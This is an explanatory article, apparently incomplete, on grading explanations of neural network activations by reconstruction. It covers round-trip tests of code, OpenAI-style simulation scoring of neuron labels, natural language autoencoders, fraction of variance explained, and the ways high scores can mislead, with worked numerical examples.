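# Reconstruction error as a test of whether an explanation is faithful

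## What does it mean to test an explanation by reconstruction?

A reconstruction test grades explanations of a neural network's internal activity. A person or a program writes an explanation of some piece of that activity, and a separate program tries to regenerate the activity from the explanation alone. The closer the copy is to the original, the better the grade. Researchers have graded descriptions of single neurons in language models this way since 2023, and in 2026 they began to do the same with whole paragraphs of English about a model's internal state. The tests need no human judge, but it is much less clear what we can conclude about the model from a good grade.

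### Activations and the missing answer key

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It passes every token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand of them, and the next layer takes that list as input. This list is called an activation. A neuron is a single unit within a layer, so its activation on a given token is one number, and researchers say that the neuron fires when the number is high. The target model is the model whose internal workings someone wants to explain.

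Nobody chose what these numbers stand for. Training adjusts the model to improve its predictions, and the numbers take whatever values help. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic announced one reconstruction method, states that the company's researchers do not know what an activation encodes, so they cannot directly check whether an explanation of it is accurate. In special cases, they can guess part of the answer in advance.

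People cannot supply the correct explanations by careful reading either. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, pointed out that anyone who understood a model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not have needed the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can collect a set of known-correct explanations to train on. The Alignment Forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* therefore calls even wild claims "implausible" rather than "false". If an explanation describes a baking recipe as a text about dogs, nobody can rule out that the underlying computation involves something to do with dogs.

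### The round trip

Reconstruction tests an explanation against the original object, so nobody needs to know what the object means. An explainer turns an object *x*, such as an activation, into an explanation *e*. A decoder receives *e* and produces *x̂*, its best attempt to reconstruct *x*. A comparison function then measures the distance between *x* and *x̂*.

Reconstruction can test a description of code. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) asked a language model to describe a stretch of code in at most 128 characters. They then replaced the code with the description, written as a to-do comment, and asked the same model to fill the gap. The round trip succeeded if the new code passed the unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves as intended. Across seven models, the round-trip success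 rate on a standard set of programming problems had a correlation of 0.96 with the models' ordinary scores on those problems.

They also noticed that the decoder might not need the description, because the surrounding code sometimes makes the missing part obvious. A raw reconstruction score therefore means little without a baseline, so they repeated the second half of the round trip with the placeholder "TODO: Implement." instead of the description and subtracted the resulting score. The best model in the comparison succeeded on 40.2% of round trips, and the descriptions accounted for 30.4 percentage points of that. For the weakest model, the descriptions contributed nothing.

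With a sensible floor and a good comparison, the method can be more accurate than careful reading. In *SONAR*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) had an independent model write code from a summary, ran the original and new programs on the same automatically generated inputs, and counted how often the outputs matched. Two human annotators had agreed on which summary was more correct in each of 84 pairs. The regeneration score matched their choice in 96% of pairs, compared with 51% and 60% for two strong language models that scored the summaries by reading them alongside the code.

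That is about as favourable as the evidence gets, and code suits this test well because anyone can run a program and a summary of code consists mostly of claims about what the program does. Even with code, the test can miss unsupported claims of other kinds. In one example from Allamanis and colleagues, a programmer had replaced "localhost" with "127.0.0.1", and one of the model's descriptions gave a motive, saying the change would avoid conflicts on a certain kind of machine. The decoder rebuilt the edit exactly from that description, and also from two descriptions that gave no motive. The motive appears nowhere in the code the model had seen, so it may be a guess, but the description scores 100% whether or not the motive is right.

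### Four properties that are easy to confuse

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) give a sample explanation of an activation, according to which it responds to apologetic vocabulary such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and its role is to make the model break bad news gently. An explanation like this could be good in four different ways.

- It may suffice: a decoder that receives it can regenerate the activation.
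- Its claim about the input may be true. Either the text contains apologetic words or it does not, and anyone with the transcript can look.
- Its claim about the computation may be true. The model really is softening bad news, and this state has a part in that.
- It may be plausible, in that a reader finds it convincing.

A reconstruction test directly measures only whether an explanation is sufficient to reconstruct the vector. Suppose the mention of "sorry" and "unfortunately" already gives the decoder everything it needs. Then, as Šekrst and Geld argue, deleting the remark about bad news doesn't change the score, and neither does replacing it with a false remark that has no effect on the reconstructed vector. The example shows only that an explanation can contain a false claim without scoring worse. How often this happens with real explanations is an empirical question.

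Much of this literature separates claims about the input from claims about the computation, because the two need different checks. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) splits a neuron's label into two hypotheses: that the neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to some concept, and that the neuron is a causal link through which the concept affects what the model does. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) separates truths that can be checked against a transcript from truths about the model's processing. For example, when a multiple-choice prompt includes a hint, rerunning the model without the hint can settle whether the model picked its answer because of it, but reading the conversation can't. A true claim about the input is also limited as evidence, because the text may mention a king while the activation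 under study carries no trace of him. The explainer has then guessed correctly about the text without describing anything in the model.

Readers notice plausibility, so it is the property most likely to mislead them. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. A program that learns to imitate human-written explanations will produce plausible ones, but they may not be faithful. Useful explanations can also be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words behind each of a model's decisions, but instead highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use it make better decisions, because the nicer-looking highlights coincide with correct answers, yet every highlight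 is a false account of how the model decided. Below, "faithful" means true of the model's internal state or computation, and being convincing or sufficient does not make an explanation faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg's survey of ways to test faithfulness already included regeneration. Where the explanation was itself a small model, such as a decision tree, researchers measured how often it made the same decisions as the original. Where it was not, they gave people an input and an explanation and asked them to predict the model's decision. Both tests rely on an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg stated explicitly, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption is weak because two quite different procedures can give identical answers on every input anyone tries. A failed regeneration is therefore stronger evidence against an explanation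 than a successful one is for it. Jacovi and Goldberg also recommended treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the process it describes must leave something out, and a search for counterexamples will always find some.

### Three choices that distinguish the methods

Three methods of explaining language models come up often. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced simulation scoring, in which a language model called the simulator reads a neuron's label and predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a verbalizer turns an activation into English text and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. The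 methods differ in what the decoder regenerates, how the decoder relates to the explainer, and how researchers use the score.

| Method | What the decoder regenerates | The decoder's relation to the explainer | Use of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-trip test of code | A piece of code | A general language model with no joint training | Grading |
| Simulation scoring | One neuron's firing over many tokens | An outside language model | Grading |
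| Sparse autoencoder | A whole activation | Joint training | Training and grading |
| Natural language autoencoder | A whole activation | Joint training | Training and grading |

A neuron's label is a general rule, so it can be checked for mistakes on many tokens. An NLA explanation describes one activation at one token, so it can be checked with only one comparison, though that comparison covers thousands of numbers.

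An outside decoder can only take words in their ordinary meaning. Its success is therefore more reassuring, but a poor score is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be good and the decoder bad at reading it. Allamanis and colleagues used one model for both directions partly because descriptions from one model can confuse another. Training the decoder alongside the explainer overcomes such misunderstandings, but the two may also come to use words in ways that differ from their ordinary meaning. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, state that nothing in their reconstruction objective requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They rely on other parts of the training to keep the text in English.

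Using the score for training increases the risk further, because it lets the explainer adapt to the grader and learn any shortcut to a high score. Allamanis and colleagues warned of the crudest shortcut, in which the describer repeats its input and the decoder copies it back, producing a perfect reconstruction without explaining anything.

### Measuring the distance

The comparison function needs as much scrutiny as the explanation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts many existing tests of neuron explanations into one mathematical framework. It reports that many commonly used metrics gave the same score after massive changes to the labels that mark where a concept is present.

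For whole activations, two measures dominate. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If both vectors have length 1, it also fixes the squared distance between them:

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 a·b = 2(1 − cosine)

The error therefore ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 4 for the opposite direction. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, write the NLA training reward as the negative of this error, after rescaling both vectors to equal length. Denamganaï notes that, as a result, the length of the reconstruction does not affect the score.

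A cosine by itself is hard to interpret, because activations tend to point in broadly similar directions and a lazy guess can look good. The fraction of variance explained, or FVE, corrects for this by dividing the error by the error of always guessing the mean:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here *h* is an activation, *ĥ* its reconstruction and *h̄* the mean of all the activations. Perfect reconstruction gives 1, guessing the mean gives 0, and anything worse than the mean gives a negative number. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses the same formula for sparse autoencoders, so it is not limited to explanations in English.

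Suppose the activations have length 1 and their variance around the mean, the denominator above, is 0.4. An FVE of 0.75 then means the average error is a quarter of 0.4, or 0.1. The average error equals 2(1 − average cosine), so the average cosine is 0.95.

Now take a decoder that throws the explanation away. For vectors of length 1 the variance equals 1 minus the squared length of the mean, so the squared length of the mean is 0.6 and its length is about 0.77. That length is also the average cosine between an activation and the mean direction. The decoder scores 0.77 without reading a word, and what the explanation has to show for itself is the climb from 0.77 to 0.95. (Stretching the mean to length 1 makes the guess slightly worse, with an error of 0.45 and an FVE of about −0.13.)

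The same cosine can mean very different things for different sets of activations. If the variance were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the mean direction alone would reach a cosine of 0.95, and a reconstruction that did no better would have an FVE of zero. FVE also needs care when compared across models or layers, because its denominator changes with the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 for their NLAs. FVE is a fraction of the variance among vectors, so a score of 0.75 does not mean that three quarters of the explanation is true. As Šekrst and Geld observe, the measure compares vectors rather than claims. An explanation with one true sentence and four false ones could score 0.75 if the decoder's reconstruction were close enough to the original vector.

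## How does a simulator score a neuron's label?

Simulation scoring grades short labels for neurons, such as "words about deadlines". Bills and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. GPT-4, a much stronger model, wrote the labels and acted as the simulator.

### From excerpts to a label

The procedure starts with a search for text on which the neuron fires strongly. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* describes OpenAI's set-up, which Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) reran with different prompts. The OpenAI researchers passed 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and recorded how strongly each neuron fired on each token. For each neuron, they kept the five excerpts with the highest peak activations.

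GPT-4 then received those excerpts as a list of tokens, each with the neuron's activation beside it, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. A few solved examples in the same prompt showed what a label should look like. GPT-4 generated a short description, which became the neuron's label.

*Automated Interpretability*, course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), reports that strongly activating examples produced better labels than random ones. But such a label describes the neuron when it fires strongly, because GPT-4's examples included little of the text that makes the neuron fire weakly.

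### From a label to predicted activations

The simulator receives the label and some new excerpts, but not the real activations. It predicts a whole number from 0 to 10 for each token, and its instructions include a warning that most answers will be 0.

A language model's output is a probability for every possible next token, and Bills and colleagues used those probabilities instead of taking the likeliest number. They looked up the probability of each number from 0 to 10, rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, and computed the expected value. Suppose the simulator gives a token a 50% chance of 0, a 30% chance of 5 and a 20% chance of 10. The simulated activation is then

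0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.5

Using the expected value allows an intermediate prediction when the simulator is uncertain. But a 3.5 can come from probability concentrated on moderate firing or split between silence and strong firing, and the score doesn't distinguish the two.

Asking about one token at a time is slow because each token needs its own run of the simulator. To avoid this, the researchers gave the simulator examples in which the activations were listed as "unknown" up to a random point and as actual numbers after it. After seeing these examples, the simulator assigns some probability to a number as the next entry at every position. The researchers could therefore fill the whole list with "unknown", run the simulator once, and read off the probabilities of the numbers at every token.

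### The correlation score

The score is the Pearson correlation between the real and simulated activations. With *a* for the real activation on a token, *s* for the simulated one, and *ā* and *s̄* for their means over all the tokens,

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)² )

The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no linear relationship. For example, an invented neuron might have the label "deadlines", and the input might be the sentence "The report is due on March 3."

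| Token | Real *a* | Simulated *s* | *a* − *ā* | *s* − *s̄* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 | 3 |
| report | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| is | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 | 3 |
| due | 4 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| on | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| March | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| . | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 | 3 |

The means are 1 and 3. The products of the deviations add up to 28. The squared deviations add up to 14 for the real activations and 72 for the simulated ones. The correlation is 28 / √(14 × 72), or about 0.88. More than half of the 28 comes from the single token "due", where the neuron fires most and the simulator predicts the highest value.

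The simulated numbers are mostly too big, but this doesn't lower the score. If we replace every *s* with *cs* + *d*, where *c* is any positive number, the mean becomes *cs̄* + *d*, so *d* cancels out of every deviation and each deviation is multiplied by *c*. The top and bottom of the fraction are both multiplied by *c*, so *r* stays the same. A simulator that predicted a weak activation of 0.8 on "due" and scaled down its other predictions in proportion would also score 0.88.

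This leniency is deliberate, because the scale from 0 to 10 is arbitrary and a phrase like "deadlines" contains no information about the neuron's units. But it makes the correlation look better than the fraction of variance explained (FVE) for the same predictions. In the example, the squared differences between *a* and *s* add up to 62, while always guessing the mean gives a total of 14. The raw FVE is therefore 1 − 62/14, or about −3.4. Choosing the best scale and offset raises it to 0.78, the square of the correlation, 0.88.

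With the best scale and offset, FVE always equals *r*². A label that scores 0.8 can therefore account for 64% of the variance in a neuron's activations, and one that scores 0.15 can account for about 2%.

### Top-activating and random text

The score also depends on which text excerpts the simulator is tested on. Most neurons rarely fire, so a handful of random excerpts may not contain any tokens that activate the neuron. The real activations are then all zero and the correlation is undefined. If the excerpts contain only one or two such tokens, the score depends almost entirely on those.

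Bills and colleagues therefore reported two kinds of score. The random-only score uses ordinary text and measures how well the label predicts the neuron in normal use. The top-and-random score adds excerpts on which the neuron fires strongly. Atkinson and Feucht give another reason for the second score. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short label can cover everything they do, but strongly activating text at least tests whether the method can describe a neuron's main behaviour.

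Random excerpts still matter in the mixed score because they expose labels that are too broad. Suppose we add a second excerpt of eight tokens, and the deadline neuron doesn't activate on any of them. If the simulator predicts all zeros, the correlation over all sixteen tokens rises slightly, from 0.88 to 0.91. If the second excerpt contains the phrase "due to rain" and the simulator predicts 8 for "due", the correlation falls to 0.71. Top-activating excerpts alone would contain few such cases.

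### Checking the score inside the model

A correlation treats the neuron as a list of numbers and ignores what the rest of the model does with them. Bills and colleagues had a more demanding test called ablation scoring. They ran the target model on some text, overwrote the neuron's activations with the simulated ones, and measured how much the model's predictions of the next token changed. For comparison, they overwrote the activations with the neuron's mean. The score is

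1 − (average change with simulated activations) / (average change with the mean activation)

They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The score has the same form as FVE. A score of 1 means the model behaves as it would with the original neuron, and 0 means the simulation is no better than a constant.

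Scale and offset matter here because the simulated values replace the neuron's real activations in the computation. In the deadline example, an 8 on "due" would be twice the neuron's real activation, so the researchers have to convert the simulated values to the neuron's own units first. The ablation score also weights errors by how much they change the model's output, so even a large error barely lowers the score if it falls on a token where the neuron has little effect.

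Atkinson and Feucht describe ablation scoring as the gold standard of the 2023 work. It took too many resources to use throughout, so the researchers relied mostly on correlation, which they found was a reasonable proxy. They also worried that labels might help the simulator in ways people couldn't understand, so they checked that people preferred the labels with higher scores.

### What the method found in GPT-2 XL

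OpenAI released labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority of labels scored poorly, and *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average score of 0.151. More than 1,000 labels, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, but most of the neurons they described were "not very interesting". Scores were lower in deeper layers, and the thousand highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers.

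Labels written by people scored higher than GPT-4's, and more capable explainers produced better labels on average. Revising the labels also raised scores. GPT-4 proposed texts that might contradict its label, the researchers ran those texts through GPT-2 XL, and GPT-4 rewrote the label using the neuron's real activations. This makes sense because GPT-4 based its first draft on only five peak excerpts, and the new texts can cover cases those excerpts left out.

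Another experiment adjusted what was being labelled instead of the label. A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's neurons, and its activation on a token is one number, as it is for a neuron. The researchers started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it and simulate its activations, and then adjusted the direction so that its real activations correlated better with the simulated ones. After repeated rounds in layer 10, the directions they found had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, while the layer's neurons averaged 0.147. GPT-4's limits in writing labels and simulating from them therefore don't fully explain the neurons' low scores. Some directions are much easier to describe than the model's neurons, although a search that optimises the score will naturally find directions on which the method does unusually well.

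Lee and colleagues reran the test with GPT-3.5 as the simulator, because OpenAI's interface did not give them GPT-4's token probabilities. Labels that GPT-4 wrote from the original prompt averaged 0.12 on random neurons. On neurons whose published labels had scored above 0.35, new labels from the same prompt averaged only 0.23. Some of that drop is regression to the mean, since these neurons were selected for their high scores, and some may come from the weaker simulator.

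Five of the authors also rated labels for neurons in this higher-scoring group while looking at the neurons' activations. They gave GPT-4's labels an average of about 4.4 out of 5, which is high given the correlation of 0.23. Either GPT-3.5 was bad at using good labels, or the raters were satisfied by labels that predicted little, and we can't tell which from these two numbers.

The same study found that the explainer did not need a number beside every token. A simpler prompt gave the plain excerpts, followed by a list of the tokens on which the neuron fired strongly. This prompt used less than half as many tokens and raised the average score of GPT-3.5's labels on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125, while the score of GPT-4's labels hardly changed.

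### Many candidates and a trained simulator

These figures describe an old model, and newer systems have long since surpassed the explainer that wrote the labels. Transluce, a research organisation, rebuilt the method in 2024 and labelled all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Neurons in this model can have positive or negative activations, so Transluce gave each neuron a separate label for each direction.

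The most effective change was to write many labels and keep the best. Choi and colleagues varied the examples in the prompt, sampled a number of candidates for each neuron, and scored them all by simulation. For example, among five candidates for one neuron in the last layer, a label describing mentions of stability and reliability scored 0.08, while one describing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Both fit a word like "stable", but only the second predicts that the neuron will fire inside "LAB".

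The average score of the best candidate label follows a power law in the number of candidates, with quickly diminishing gains. To get more from each sample, the researchers collected the best of 50 candidates for each of 2,000 neurons and trained the explainer, GPT-4o-mini, to write similar labels. They then kept the best of 25 labels from the trained explainer for every neuron in the model.

Scoring that many candidates with a large prompted model would have cost too much, so they trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict all the activations directly from a label and an excerpt. The whole project cost about 4.6 cents per neuron.

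On a test set of 100 neurons, the automatic labels averaged 0.61 and those of a human expert 0.55. The expert, one of the authors, could revise a label after seeing its score, and tried about three labels per neuron. The comparison somewhat favours the automatic method, which had 25 attempts per neuron and was scored by a simulator trained on labels much like its own. The researchers repeated the test with a simulator that had no such training, the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with a prompt modelled on the one from 2023. The automatic labels still scored higher, but the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34.

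The same labels can therefore score 0.61 or 0.38, depending on the simulator. Training presumably improves a simulator, as Choi and colleagues expected, but they also warn that a trained simulator may learn patterns linking labels to activations that people could not interpret. It could then give high scores to labels that are less useful to a reader. In 2023 the score was mainly used to grade finished labels. Choi and colleagues use it to select labels and produce the explainer's training data, so any quirk of the simulator can spread into the labels.

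### Neurons in image models

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, extended simulation to models that classify images, and tested the assumption that a neuron's strongest activations matter most. They switched off the neurons of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, one at a time and measured the effect on the model's accuracy and error for 50,000 images. The 100 images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect on average, and the top tenth of images accounted for less than a third.

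Their labels therefore cover the whole range of activations. Each label is a weighted list of concepts, and the simulated activation is a weighted sum such as

s = w₁ × P(dog in the image) + w₂ × P(pet in the image)

Ordinary regression finds the weights, and a search adds up to ten concepts, stopping when they no longer improve the prediction enough. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Earlier methods used the images with the highest activations and missed the dogs.

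The simulator is SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a phrase matches an image. Oikarinen and Weng argue that the explainer and the simulator should be different models, because a model that scores its own labels may share the misunderstanding or the uninterpretable code that produced them. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 for both. Oikarinen and Weng used two versions of SigLIP, which separates the roles only partly, but their method kept its advantage with a simulator from another model family.

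For ResNet-50, their labels reached an average correlation of 0.38 on 10,000 unselected images, about twice that of the best earlier method. Their ablation score was 0.07. Across all the methods, ablation scores rose roughly with the square of the correlation, as expected if an ablation score behaves like a fraction of variance. Correlation can therefore rank labels well but overstate how much of the neuron they capture.

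| Study | Units explained | Simulator | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL neurons | Prompted GPT-4 | 0.15 |
| Lee and colleagues | Random GPT-2 XL neurons, original prompt | Prompted GPT-3.5 | 0.12 |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B neurons | Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B neurons | Prompted Llama-3.1-70B | 0.38 |
| Oikarinen and Weng | ResNet-50 neurons | SigLIP | 0.38 |

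These averages shouldn't be read as a ranking, because the models, the simulators and the mix of strong and random examples all differ. Each of these can change the score even when the quality of the labels stays the same.

### Current methods, and labels without excerpts

The 2023 method is still used, with newer models. Neuronpedia, a public website of labels for model components, offers OpenAI's original labelling method, adapted to newer explainers, as *oai_token-act-pair*. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use several cooperating language-model agents to separate the different things a neuron responds to, and refine each description with feedback from the neuron's activations. They still judge the results by correlation with the real activations.

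Researchers now often label features, the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. A dictionary can contain hundreds of thousands of features, so predicting each one's activation on every token takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced scores that need less compute, including detection, in which a model only decides whether an excerpt activates the feature.

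A newer approach skips the excerpts and trains a model to describe its own features. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that this takes only a small amount of training, and that a model explains its own features better than other models can explain them, even when those models are more capable.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) add a feature's direction to a model's activations at one layer while the model processes a fixed request for an explanation. They train only the later layers to answer with the feature's label, and they don't show the model any text that activates the feature. They take the training labels from Neuronpedia and use another language model to filter out the vague and poorly supported ones.

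The models came from Google's Gemma 3 family. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, produced labels that agreed with the reference for 52.3% of unseen features in a broad sample. Agreement was 56.1% in a sample with more reliable reference labels and 80.5% among features near the start of the dictionary, which the autoencoder's training prioritises. Without the training, the same model's agreement was between 1% and 3%. The trained model also handled a second dictionary for the same layer without further training, which suggests that it had learned something about directions in that layer rather than just memorising one dictionary.

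Labeling a new dictionary with the trained model takes much less compute, but checking its labels against reference labels is not a reconstruction test. Another language model judges whether the two phrases match, and neither phrase is used to predict activations. The reference labels themselves come from top-activating excerpts, so the trained model can learn their mistakes, and it gets a lower score when its label is better than the reference. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not establish correctness.

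One of their examples shows what simulation could add. Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model's answer is "forever". In the excerpts that activate the feature most, the strongest token is consistently "forever". A simulator given Neuronpedia's label would presumably predict strong firing on "eternal" as well, while one given "forever" would not. Running the target model on a few sentences containing "eternal" would show which prediction is right.

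## What does a high simulation score leave undecided?

A high simulation score shows that a label predicts a neuron's activations on the test excerpts. Those excerpts usually come from a single body of text, and researchers often pick half of them because the neuron fires strongly there. The score also doesn't measure how the neuron affects the model's output. For any of these reasons, a wrong or misleading label can still score high.

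### Labels that fit only one dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, by reading the sentences that activated each neuron most. In data from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they began with dates and reported historical events. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Any of these patterns would make a convincing label for the neuron, but none fits the other datasets.

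Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held a neuron's top sentences or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and only 14% of the random selections, but the average neuron showed about 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Random directions in the layer produced patterns just as often as neurons did. This is partly because each dataset covers a narrow range of English and occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. Sentences close together in that space also tend to be similar, so the top sentences for almost any direction will have something in common.

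Held-out excerpts might not expose the mistake if they came from the same dataset. A label about the meaning of songs might predict neuron 221 quite well on Quora questions the explainer had never seen. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets. A large web corpus is more varied than Quora questions and should reduce the problem, but scores still depend heavily on the text used.

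In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same sparse-autoencoder features under different conditions. They measured the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. This share, called the intraclass correlation, is near 1 for a reliable score. When they changed the corpus, it was 0.03 for simulation scores in one model and 0.16 in the other. Some change between corpora is legitimate, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia, but reliability was also poor between two collections of general web text. The intraclass correlation was about zero when they drew new activating excerpts from the same corpus. The average score over all features was steadier, between 0.57 and 0.71 across the four corpora in the smaller model. An average can therefore be informative even when a single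 feature's score mostly reflects which excerpts were sampled.

A label can also fit every activating excerpt and still be too general. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that an existing method labelled "third-person singular verbs", but texts written to fit that label did not activate it. The feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles, which is a third-person singular verb, so the label fit the excerpts but was far too general. Oikarinen and colleagues treat spurious correlations of this kind as a case of excessive breadth, where all the top excerpts contain the concept but many other texts that contain it do not activate the neuron.

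### Why broad labels score well

The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" is too broad for this feature, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Precision is the share of texts matching the label that make the feature fire, so a label that is too broad lowers it. Recall is the share of texts making the feature fire that match the label, so a label that is too narrow lowers it.

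Suppose, for simplicity, that the feature either activates on a sentence or doesn't. A test has five sentences that activate it, three with "don't stop" and two with "won't stop", and five random sentences without the word "stop". The correct label and the broad one make the same predictions on all ten, so both get a perfect score. Now suppose the test also includes five sentences with phrases like "bus stop" and "stop the car", which don't activate the feature.

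| Label | Recall (all 15) | Precision (all 15) | Correlation (first 10) | Correlation (all 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "stop" | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.6 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

Precision can separate the correct label from the broad one, but recall can't, even with the extra sentences. The correlation depends on which sentences are tested. The broad label scores higher than the narrow one on the first ten sentences but lower on the full set of fifteen. EleutherAI warned that simulation scoring is biased toward recall, since a simulator could mark "stop" in every context and still get a high correlation.

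Random excerpts are supposed to catch broad labels, but they rarely contain the right counterexample. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The test has five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. If a fraction *p* of the excerpts in the corpus contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

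1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the mistake goes undetected in about 99.5% of tests. The label can then get a perfect score even though its precision is only 0.5.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this concern into two sanity checks for metrics. They started with the best available concept for each neuron and a record of which inputs contain it. In the missing-labels test, they randomly deleted half of the positive marks in that record, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they added random positive marks to about double the total, which imitates a label that is too broad. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in both tests.

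Only five of the 18 metrics passed. One was ordinary correlation, which fell for more than 99% of real neurons in each test. Correlation measured on the mix of top-activating and random inputs fell for 88% of neurons after deletions but only 60% after additions. Recall never fell after additions. In a separate experiment on neurons with known concepts, ordinary correlation was the best metric overall at scoring correct labels above incorrect ones, while correlation on the mixed inputs ranked in the bottom half.

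The problem therefore comes more from the sampling than from the correlation formula. Uniform sampling would fix it, but the sample would have to be enormous for features that rarely fire. Writing new text to fit the label requires less text but has the opposite bias. Every sentence written for "stop after don't" will contain "don't", so the test can't show that the feature also fires after "won't". The same bias matters in the "Hates" example. If the feature doesn't fire on the generated texts, that is good evidence against "third-person singular verbs", but strong activation on texts written for a narrower label would not show that the label covers everything the feature responds to.

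### A direct test of the highest-scoring labels

Huang and colleagues looked for text that would expose labels that were too broad or too narrow. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences. To test recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered it.

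On average, the labels had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" didn't fire on "Thursday" in one sentence but did fire in another about Philadelphia. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56 and correlated at −0.1 with the simulation score. The simulation scores were all between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that makes a strong correlation less likely. The result suggests that a label with a score of 0.95 is no more reliable than one with 0.8, though it doesn't show that simulation scores are uninformative across their whole range.

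The test is strict in that it counts any activation above zero as firing, while the simulation score depends mostly on strong activations. OpenAI had claimed only that a score above 0.8 meant that, according to GPT-4, a label accounted for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. But someone who sees the label "days of the week" in a database is unlikely to realise that it may describe only the neuron's strongest activations.

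Labels can also be ambiguous. One neuron's label is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which doesn't specify whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". A simulator has to use some interpretation of the label, which may differ from the reader's. Huang and colleagues suggest writing labels in a formal language, such as a programming language, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) tries a structured one. Exact phrasing seems to matter less than vagueness. When van der Ben and colleagues only paraphrased the labels, simulation scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.86 in one model and 0.93 in the other, although a paraphrase of a vague label is usually just as vague.

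### Detection and fuzzing

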